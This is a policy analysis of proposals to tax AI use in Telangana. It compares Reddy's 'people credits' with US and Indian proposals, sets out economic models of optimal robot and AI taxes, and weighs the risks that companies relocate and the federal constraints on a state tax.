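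Another of his ideas needs no new tax. A company that replaces staff with AI lowers its costs, so it makes more profit and pays more income tax, and the government could set that extra tax aside for the people who lost their jobs. This could work for an ordinary Indian company but would fail at many of Hyderabad's GCCs. Suppose the bank's centre charges its parent its costs plus 15 percent. If it saves Rs 2.4 crore in graduate salaries and spends Rs 1.2 crore on AI, its costs fall by Rs 1.2 crore and its Indian profit falls by Rs 18 lakh, so India would collect less tax.

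Mohapatra was cautious, saying that tax "could be one part of a solution" and pointing out that India has given foreign companies that use Indian data centres a tax holiday until 2047. No statement from the Union government on taxing AI use has come to light, and neither has a similar plan from another Indian state or party. Reddy's proposal seems to be the only one so far from an Indian head of government, state or national.

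### How they compare with people credits

| Proposal | Who pays | Must anyone prove a job was lost? | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People credits | "AI firms", probably developers | Unclear, but yes if the charge is per job | People who lose jobs, and "society" |
| Sanders | Companies with over $200 million a year from AI | No | The American public |
| Casar | Large AI developers and sellers, and some users of open-weight models | Only for open-weight models, where officials must link use to lower staff costs | People in publicly funded jobs |
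| Amodei | AI developers | No | Not specified |
| Weinberg | AI customers, through a surcharge | Not to collect the tax, but probably to claim from it | Displaced workers |
| Shah | Companies with windfall gains from AI | No, but officials must estimate the gain | Not specified, though meant to cushion job losses |
| Yang | AI companies | No | Workers, through lower taxes |
| Rajan | Companies that use AI | Not specified | Not specified |
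| Mohapatra's levy | Companies that use AI | Not to collect the tax, but probably to claim from it | Retrenched workers, mainly through training |

People credits most resemble Weinberg's plan, which also reserves the money for displaced workers. Sanders's and Casar's plans, the two that specify how to spend the money without requiring proof of displacement, avoid that requirement by helping a much wider group. Telangana could follow Casar and create jobs for unemployed graduates in general. That would reach the 60 people the bank never hired, but would cost much more than compensating a few thousand testers.

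Casar would also dispute Reddy's emphasis on training. He compared relying on it during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic", because training doesn't help if there are no jobs afterwards. Reddy would presumably answer that tourism, factories and green energy would provide jobs, but he has not said how many.

### Objections and replies

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, argues that taxing AI would slow it down and push development to other countries (Fulton, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). Casar agrees that a tax would slow adoption, but calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers time to adapt. On competition with China, he replies that a country with mass unemployment isn't leading the world. Neither reply addresses the worry that American customers would avoid the tax by buying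 from foreign suppliers. A charge on imports, like Mohapatra's, would deal with that better.

Many economists would rather tax profits, because a tax on AI use can stop a company from adopting a tool that would make it more productive. In Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution warn that a special AI tax would do far less than its supporters hope, and they favour broader changes to how the United States taxes capital. Casar replies that employers may dismiss workers before AI companies show a profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Their losses are also a reason for caution, because a charge on revenue burdens an unprofitable company just as heavily as a profitable one, as Mohapatra observed about digital taxes in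 general.

Casar has the better argument for a government that wants money soon. The economists probably have the better argument in the long run, provided the government can tax the profits. Telangana can't tax them, so Reddy doesn't really have this choice.

AI may not cause mass unemployment. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who backs Casar's bill, replies that the tax would then raise little. But it could still raise a lot, because developers would owe 3 percent of their revenue whether or not anyone lost a job, and AI could sell extremely well by helping people work. Casar gives a stronger reply, that he would rather prepare for a crisis that never comes than be caught unprepared.

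Finally, developers may respond to a tax by raising their prices. Mohapatra thinks large technology companies would pass on an indirect tax. Casar insists on charging "AI providers, not consumers", but that can't stop providers from raising prices. Weinberg intends his surcharge partly to make AI more expensive. Higher prices would defeat much of the purpose for Reddy, who wanted companies worth trillions to pay.

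## What a tax on automation would do, and the risk for a state acting alone

Greg Casar sees slower adoption of AI as a benefit of his tax, while many economists see it as a drawback. Several papers model when a tax that discourages automation does more good than harm. Their results range from a subsidy for AI to a tax of about a third of the replaced worker's wage. Most of these papers consider a single country that sets its own income tax. Telangana doesn't set income tax, and it competes with other states for the companies it might tax.

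### The case against taxing machines

The standard objection to taxing automation rests on a theorem that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under the theorem, a government shouldn't tax the things companies buy to produce something else, such as robots or AI services, even if its other taxes distort people's choices. The government should let companies produce as much as they can, tax what people earn or spend, and use the money to help those who lose out.

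If a bank in Hyderabad hires 60 fewer graduates, saves Rs 2.4 crore in salaries and spends Rs 1.2 crore on AI, it gains Rs 1.2 crore. A 25 percent tax on that gain would raise Rs 30 lakh, or Rs 50,000 for each missing graduate, and the bank would still use AI. A tax high enough to stop the bank from using AI would save the 60 posts, but it would raise no revenue, and nobody would get the Rs 1.2 crore.

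*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies similar reasoning to taxes on robots, computing power and tokens. Its abstract, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Korinek and Lockwood on Public Finance in the Age of AI*, points towards taxes on consumption if AI displaces human labour. Brookings' *Future tax policy*, which presents the same research, stresses that timing matters, since some reforms make sense as AI starts to displace workers, while others could make the economy less efficient.

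But the 1971 theorem holds only if the government can tax each kind of labour at its own rate. In practice, income taxes treat a software tester and a nurse on the same salary alike, even if AI threatens only the tester's job. The case for taxing robots starts from this limitation.

### Small taxes on robots

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, modelled an American economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive. The government in the model wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what work they do.

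That makes generous help expensive. If the government gives money to everyone with a routine worker's income, an engineer can cut her hours, earn that income and collect the money too. The higher her hourly wage, the fewer hours she has to work to do this. A robot tax makes this less attractive because it narrows the gap between engineers' and routine workers' wages. In the simplest version of the model, a company can give a task to either a robot or a routine worker, so the worker's wage equals the cost of the robot, including tax. A 5 percent robot tax then raises routine wages by 5 percent and lowers engineers' wages somewhat. The government can afford to be more generous to routine workers, but the economy loses some output.

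In this model, introducing a small tax is always worthwhile as long as routine workers still have jobs and the engineers' temptation limits what the government can give. A very low tax does almost no harm because it barely changes how companies produce, and it narrows the wage gap, which helps straight away.

The best tax is still low and temporary. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro's December 2020 revision of *Should Robots Be Taxed?* puts it at 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after that, before it falls to zero. The result depends on the assumption that people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The tax helps older routine workers, who are stuck in their occupations, but too much help for routine workers would discourage young people, who can still choose, from learning something else.

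For Telangana, this is a stronger argument for helping a 45-year-old tester than for helping a graduate who can still retrain. Reddy's forecast was mainly about entry-level jobs, where the case for a tax is weakest in the model. The model also doesn't support taxing robots to replace lost income tax, because in it automation raises total tax revenue. Revenue may not rise in Hyderabad, where much of the gain from AI in a GCC could go to the parent company abroad.

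*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. Its formula needs only the effect of robots on wages at each level of income, which economists can measure. One of the studies it uses found that each additional robot per 1,000 American workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent between 1990 and 2007.

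*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the published version of their paper puts the best tax at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Their April 2022 draft gave 3.78 to 6.42 percent, so the estimate depends on the details, but both ranges are low. Werning told Dizikes that people who imagine a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

In their model too, the best robot tax would be zero if the government could tax each kind of worker separately. The best robot tax may also fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each extra robot can affect wages less.

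Both studies used American data, and the second relied on evidence about industrial robots. AI may change wages faster than robots and affect different people, so a study of AI could produce a higher rate. There appears to be no comparable estimate for Indian office work.

### A much larger tax in "The AI Layoff Trap"

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the strongest case for taxing AI. It argues that a company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales are other companies'.

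This example uses their illustrative proportions. A worker earns Rs 4 lakh a year, and AI can do the job for Rs 1.2 lakh, so the company saves Rs 2.8 lakh by automating. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of Rs 2.8 lakh. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses Rs 1.4 lakh in sales. If the industry has ten equal companies, the one that automated loses only Rs 14,000 of those sales, and its nine rivals lose the other Rs 1.26 lakh.

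Companies automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job costs more to hand over to AI. A company acting alone continues until the cost of automating the next job reaches Rs 2.66 lakh, which is its saving on that job minus its own lost sales. If the ten companies decided together, they would count the sales lost by all ten and stop at Rs 1.4 lakh. They automate 1.9 times as much when each acts alone, and this ratio approaches two as the number of companies grows.

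Everyone ends up worse off, including the owners. The companies can foresee this but can't prevent it. Each does better by automating, no matter what the others do, so a promise to hold back would not last.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the model to test the usual remedies:

- **A tax on profits** doesn't change the decision. If automating a job adds Rs 1 lakh to profit, a 30 percent tax leaves Rs 70,000, and the company still automates.
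- **A universal basic income** raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not companies automate. It protects living standards, but companies automate just as much.
- **Retraining** helps to the extent that displaced workers recover their lost income.
- **Giving workers shares** in their company's profits also helps, but under the paper's assumptions it can't solve the whole problem.
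- **A tax on each automated job** solves it if the tax equals the sales that other companies lose, which is Rs 1.26 lakh in the example.

The last of these works like a carbon tax, since it charges companies for harm they would otherwise ignore. The government could spend the money on retraining, which would help more people back into good jobs and reduce the tax needed later. This resembles Reddy's combination of people credits and a large training system. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests taxing companies' use of AI, because a tax on profits doesn't target the replacement of workers and may penalise good business decisions.

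The result depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, companies would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Past layoffs have usually caused lasting losses, so the assumption is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how much AI layoffs will change workers' earnings. The proportions in the example are illustrative. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when people spend less, so it may overstate how hard the trap is to escape. The paper describes a weakness in the economy that could become serious, but doesn't claim that the crisis has begun.

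The model fits Hyderabad's GCCs poorly. A London bank doesn't lose customers when its Hyderabad office hires fewer graduates, because those graduates were never going to open accounts in London. The city's landlords, restaurants and shops lose the spending instead. That is still a cost to Telangana, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. But Reddy couldn't use the argument's most surprising claim, that a tax would raise companies' own profits, to persuade the GCCs.

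### When to start taxing AI

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) recommends subsidising AI at first and taxing it later. Its model divides workers into cognitive and manual, and assumes that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual ones. When cognitive workers earn more, AI narrows the gap and makes it easier for the government to help manual workers. The government should then subsidise AI for much the same reason that it should tax robots in the earlier models.

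The paper's advice reverses once AI has lowered office wages so far that cognitive workers find manual jobs attractive. From then on, the government should tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machinery. Adding a basic income doesn't change this result. The paper gives no rates or dates.

This suggests that the time for a tax in Telangana would come when many software testers seriously considered becoming electricians. Reddy seems to expect something like that. According to Andhrajyothy, he said in September that AI had not replaced blue-collar jobs, predicted good prospects for plumbers and electricians, and said the state's skills university would aim to create such jobs. But Hyderabad's employment figures do not yet show office workers moving into manual trades, so by this model a tax in 2026 would probably be too early.

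### What the models would charge one bank

The table applies each result to the bank that spends Rs 1.2 crore a year on AI and hires 60 fewer graduates at Rs 4 lakh each. The rates are for robots, so applying them to AI spending gives only rough figures.

| | Best tax | The bank's bill for a year | The case for a tax disappears if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1 percent now, zero eventually | Rs 6.1 lakh | Workers can easily change occupation |
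| Costinot and Werning | 1 to 3.7 percent | Rs 1.2 lakh to Rs 4.4 lakh | Robots don't widen pay gaps |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | About 35 percent of the wage for each job, with many companies | Rs 84 lakh | Displaced workers soon earn as much as before |
| Growiec and colleagues | A subsidy first, then a tax | No rate given | Office workers still have no reason to prefer manual jobs |

The highest tax bill is about 14 times the next highest because the papers measure different harms. The robot taxes are small additions to an income tax that already does most of the redistribution. The larger tax covers lost spending, which the robot models leave out. The lower rates are better supported because economists estimated them from real wages. The higher rate would be the better guide if AI displaced people much faster than they could find new work.

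None of these taxes has compensation as its main purpose. At 3.7 percent, the bank would pay Rs 7,400 for each graduate it did not hire. The larger tax would raise Rs 1.4 lakh for each, which is closer to what Reddy seems to want, but only if the bank still automated despite the tax.

Telangana can't follow the standard advice to tax income or profits instead, because those taxes belong to the Union. Costinot and Werning found that when income taxes are far from ideal, large taxes on machines could make sense, but the benefit to society was minimal. A state with few tax powers therefore has a reason to tax AI, but it shouldn't expect the tax to achieve much of what an income tax would.

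### Who owns the AI

Foreign ownership gives a state a better reason to tax AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes a country where foreigners own part of the capital and the AI, so the income from that part goes abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality at home is the same whether this income goes to foreigners or to an AI system that nobody controls.

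If Telangana taxed AI owned by people in California, its residents would keep some income that would otherwise leave the state. The standard objection that such a tax discourages output is weaker here, because Telangana might never have benefited much from that output. Customers in the state could still pay for the tax through higher prices.

The same paper favours taxing capital, including computers and robots, to fund payments to everyone. It predicts that most income will go to the owners of this hardware once AI can do all essential work. This advice is for a distant and uncertain future, and it suits a national government better than a state, because a tax on computers gives their owners a reason to put them somewhere else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their own proposed tax could push automation offshore if only one place adopted it. They suggest international coordination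 or a charge at the border, but Telangana has no customs border with Karnataka or Andhra Pradesh.

### Whether companies would leave

The unnamed experts in Telangana Today's March report warned that a special tax might stop companies from choosing Telangana. That is plausible for new investment, but the tax is less likely to drive out companies already in Hyderabad.

A planned data centre can move most easily. Its customers may be anywhere, and several Indian states can offer the land, power, water and fast connection it needs. Once the owner has spent thousands of crores on a building and a grid connection, the data centre can hardly move, although the owner can still expand elsewhere.

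A GCC is harder to move. The bank would have to rehire or relocate 1,000 people who know its systems, and many would rather join another company in Hyderabad. But the bank could easily send its next 200 jobs to Bengaluru or Pune. When Dasoju Sravan complained about Cognizant, he blamed Reddy for losing a planned expansion, not an existing office.

Sales to local customers can't move to another state. A hospital in Hyderabad that needs AI to read scans will buy it from somebody, and the seller can't replace that hospital with one in Chennai. The seller can send the invoice from an office in another state, but the hospital still uses the AI in Telangana.

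Most research on how taxes affect business location comes from the United States. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies and concluded that typical state and local incentives decide the location of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that get them, and that the others would have made much the same choice anyway. Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh's *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (2019) found that taxes do affect employment at companies that operate in several states. When a state raised its corporate tax rate by a tenth, for example from 5 to 5.5 percent, these companies cut employment there by about 4 percent. Roughly half of the effect came from activity moving to other states.

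Ritam Chaurey's *Location-Based Tax Incentives* (2017) examined generous tax breaks that India's Union government gave to industry in the Himalayan states of Uttarakhand and Himachal Pradesh from 2003. Employment, output and the number of factories rose strongly, but Chaurey found no sign that factories had moved there from neighbouring areas. Large tax breaks can therefore attract new activity without causing existing factories to relocate. The study covers factories, however, and offices may be easier to move.

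A recent exchange in the Telangana assembly suggests that incentives have limits. A member of the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party complained that the state had built an IT hub in Nizamabad, a smaller city, but local people had seen no benefit. The IT minister, D. Sridhar Babu, replied that he had urged companies such as TCS, Microsoft and Infosys to open offices there, and they had asked about schools, hospitals and five-star hotels. He said the government would consider special incentives, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana Assembly* (2026). Hyderabad already has these amenities, so it can probably charge companies a little more than Nizamabad could.

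Either tax also seems too small to make the bank close an office. If its 1,000 employees earn an average of Rs 10 lakh each, an invented figure, its payroll is Rs 100 crore. The highest robot-tax bill in the table would be 0.06 percent of that, and the Layoff Trap bill 0.84 percent. Differences in rent or salaries between Hyderabad and Bengaluru could easily be larger.

Uncertainty about the tax may deter investors more than the tax itself. Reddy named no rate, and a company planning a ten-year investment has to allow for a small tax growing. In September he promised investors that Telangana's policies would not change even when its governments did, according to Andhrajyothy. An unfinished plan for a new tax on the same industry weakens that promise. Publishing a maximum rate or openly dropping the idea would probably reassure investors more than silence.

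A tax on automation also has a loophole that matters especially for GCCs. If Telangana charged the bank for each job its Hyderabad office automated, the bank could cut those jobs, move the work to London and have AI do it there. The jobs would be gone, but the Hyderabad office would owe nothing because it had automated nothing. The state could charge for every lost job regardless of the reason, but the charge would then also apply to jobs cut for ordinary business reasons.

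### Rs 10 crore for each promised job

Telangana has made no progress on people credits, but it has secured the kind of investment that such a tax might deter. On 5 September 2026 it reached an agreement with HyperVault, an affiliate of TCS, for the one-gigawatt data centre in Bharat Future City, where Reddy also plans his AI City. The site covers 264 acres, and the company expects to finish in 18 to 24 months. Reddy wants to open it on 2 June 2028, the anniversary of the state's creation, a few months before the next assembly election is due.

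Five other states competed for the project, according to Andhrajyothy. Reddy had asked the chairman of Tata Sons, the group's holding company, for a large investment when they met in Davos in January. He promised the company all the facilities and permits it needs, as well as a new road to the area, which he will name after the late industrialist Ratan Tata. The price of the land and any concessions on electricity are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the state gave up to win the project.

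TCS, HyperVault and their partners plan to invest up to Rs 70,000 crore in a project with 7,000 promised jobs. That is up to Rs 10 crore per job, enough to pay a graduate's salary of Rs 4 lakh a year for 250 years. The investment per direct job would be higher, because Andhrajyothy (2026), on the day of the deal, described the 7,000 as direct and indirect jobs. If half were indirect, it would be up to Rs 20 crore. Construction would also create temporary jobs, but the reports don't make clear whether the 7,000 includes them.

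The risk of deterring investment should worry Reddy more for future GCCs than for the next data centre, because data centres create few jobs. If a tax drove away the whole data centre project, Telangana would lose about 7,000 jobs, less than 1 percent of its IT workforce, along with the investment, some tax revenue and a good deal of prestige. But the GCCs employ over three lakh people, so the state could lose more jobs from a tax that slowed their growth by a few percent than from the loss of the largest data centre in India.

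When a member of the assembly raised data centres' use of electricity in September, Sridhar Babu said the government would consider their needs only after those of homes and farms. He added that they would get special attention because IT companies depend on them, The Siasat Daily reported. The hypothetical electricity tax of 10 paise a unit would cost this data centre Rs 88 crore a year, about 0.13 percent of the planned investment. With five other states bidding, even that small cost might have changed the company's choice of state before it signed.

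### The Union's tax holiday until 2047

The Union government is trying to attract the same companies with a tax holiday, introduced in the Finance Act 2026, for foreign companies that use an Indian company's data centre services. In his interview with Deccan Chronicle, J.B. Mohapatra saw a contradiction between this exemption and a new tax on AI, although he also said that one would fall on production and the other on consumption.

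The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, set out the terms of the tax holiday in her budget speech on 1 February 2026. It is for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. If the data centre's owner belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the owner can declare a profit of 15 percent on its costs, and tax officials will accept that figure.

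Suppose an American AI developer rents servers at the new data centre in Hyderabad. It pays no Indian tax on its profits from customers in Singapore. Without the tax holiday, India might have treated the servers as a fixed place of business and taxed some of those profits. HyperVault, as an Indian company, still owes tax on the rent it earns. When the developer sells to a hospital in Hyderabad, the sale goes through a reseller that pays Indian tax on its own profit. That profit may be small, since the reseller could pass most of the hospital's money on to the developer.

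The tax holiday therefore gives up only tax based on where the servers are, so India can still tax what Indians buy. A Union tax on the use of AI in India would not contradict the holiday, though investors might still see it as a reversal of policy.

### Taxing use instead of location

This distinction gives Reddy his best reply to the industry. A state can welcome investment and still tax the gains from AI, provided that a company can't lower its tax bill by investing elsewhere. A tax on sales to customers in Telangana meets that condition, because the developer owes the same amount on the hospital's subscription whether its servers are in Hyderabad or Virginia.

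*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the United Kingdom, which also imports much of its AI. In its simulation, a levy on the value of AI used in the UK raises the same revenue whether the servers are in London or Oregon. A tax on the servers loses revenue when they move abroad.

A profits tax can work in a similar way if it is based on where a company's customers are instead of where its offices are. Wealthy countries negotiated such a plan, Pillar One, to share some of the profits of the largest multinationals among the countries where those companies sell. According to Deccan Chronicle's interview with Mohapatra, the plan stalled when the United States withdrew.

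Telangana can't use either approach, because it can't tax profits and the Constitution stops it from taxing AI services that come from abroad or from another state. The reseller rule in the tax holiday helps only a little. If the reseller were in Hyderabad, the state could tax its sale to the hospital as a local sale through GST, but the reseller could move to Mumbai far more easily than a data centre could.

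Telangana could probably collect a welfare fee from employers, including GCCs with staff in the state, and an electricity tax from data centres that draw power there. A company could avoid both charges by choosing another state. The industry's objection is therefore much stronger against these charges than against the tax Reddy described at Harvard.

The Union government could tax the use of AI at the same rate everywhere in India, so the tax would give companies no reason to prefer Karnataka to Telangana. A GCC's parent could still move work to Poland or the Philippines, unless the tax exempted AI that an office uses for customers abroad. That exemption would protect Hyderabad's exports, but the tax would then miss many of the jobs Reddy was worried about.

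The Union would also have to consider American retaliation. Mohapatra told Deccan Chronicle that the United States routinely treats taxes on its digital companies as hostile trade measures and responds with its own. The equalisation levies that India withdrew had raised very little money. A state government has even less bargaining power than the Union, so Reddy would need the Union to impose the tax and defend it.
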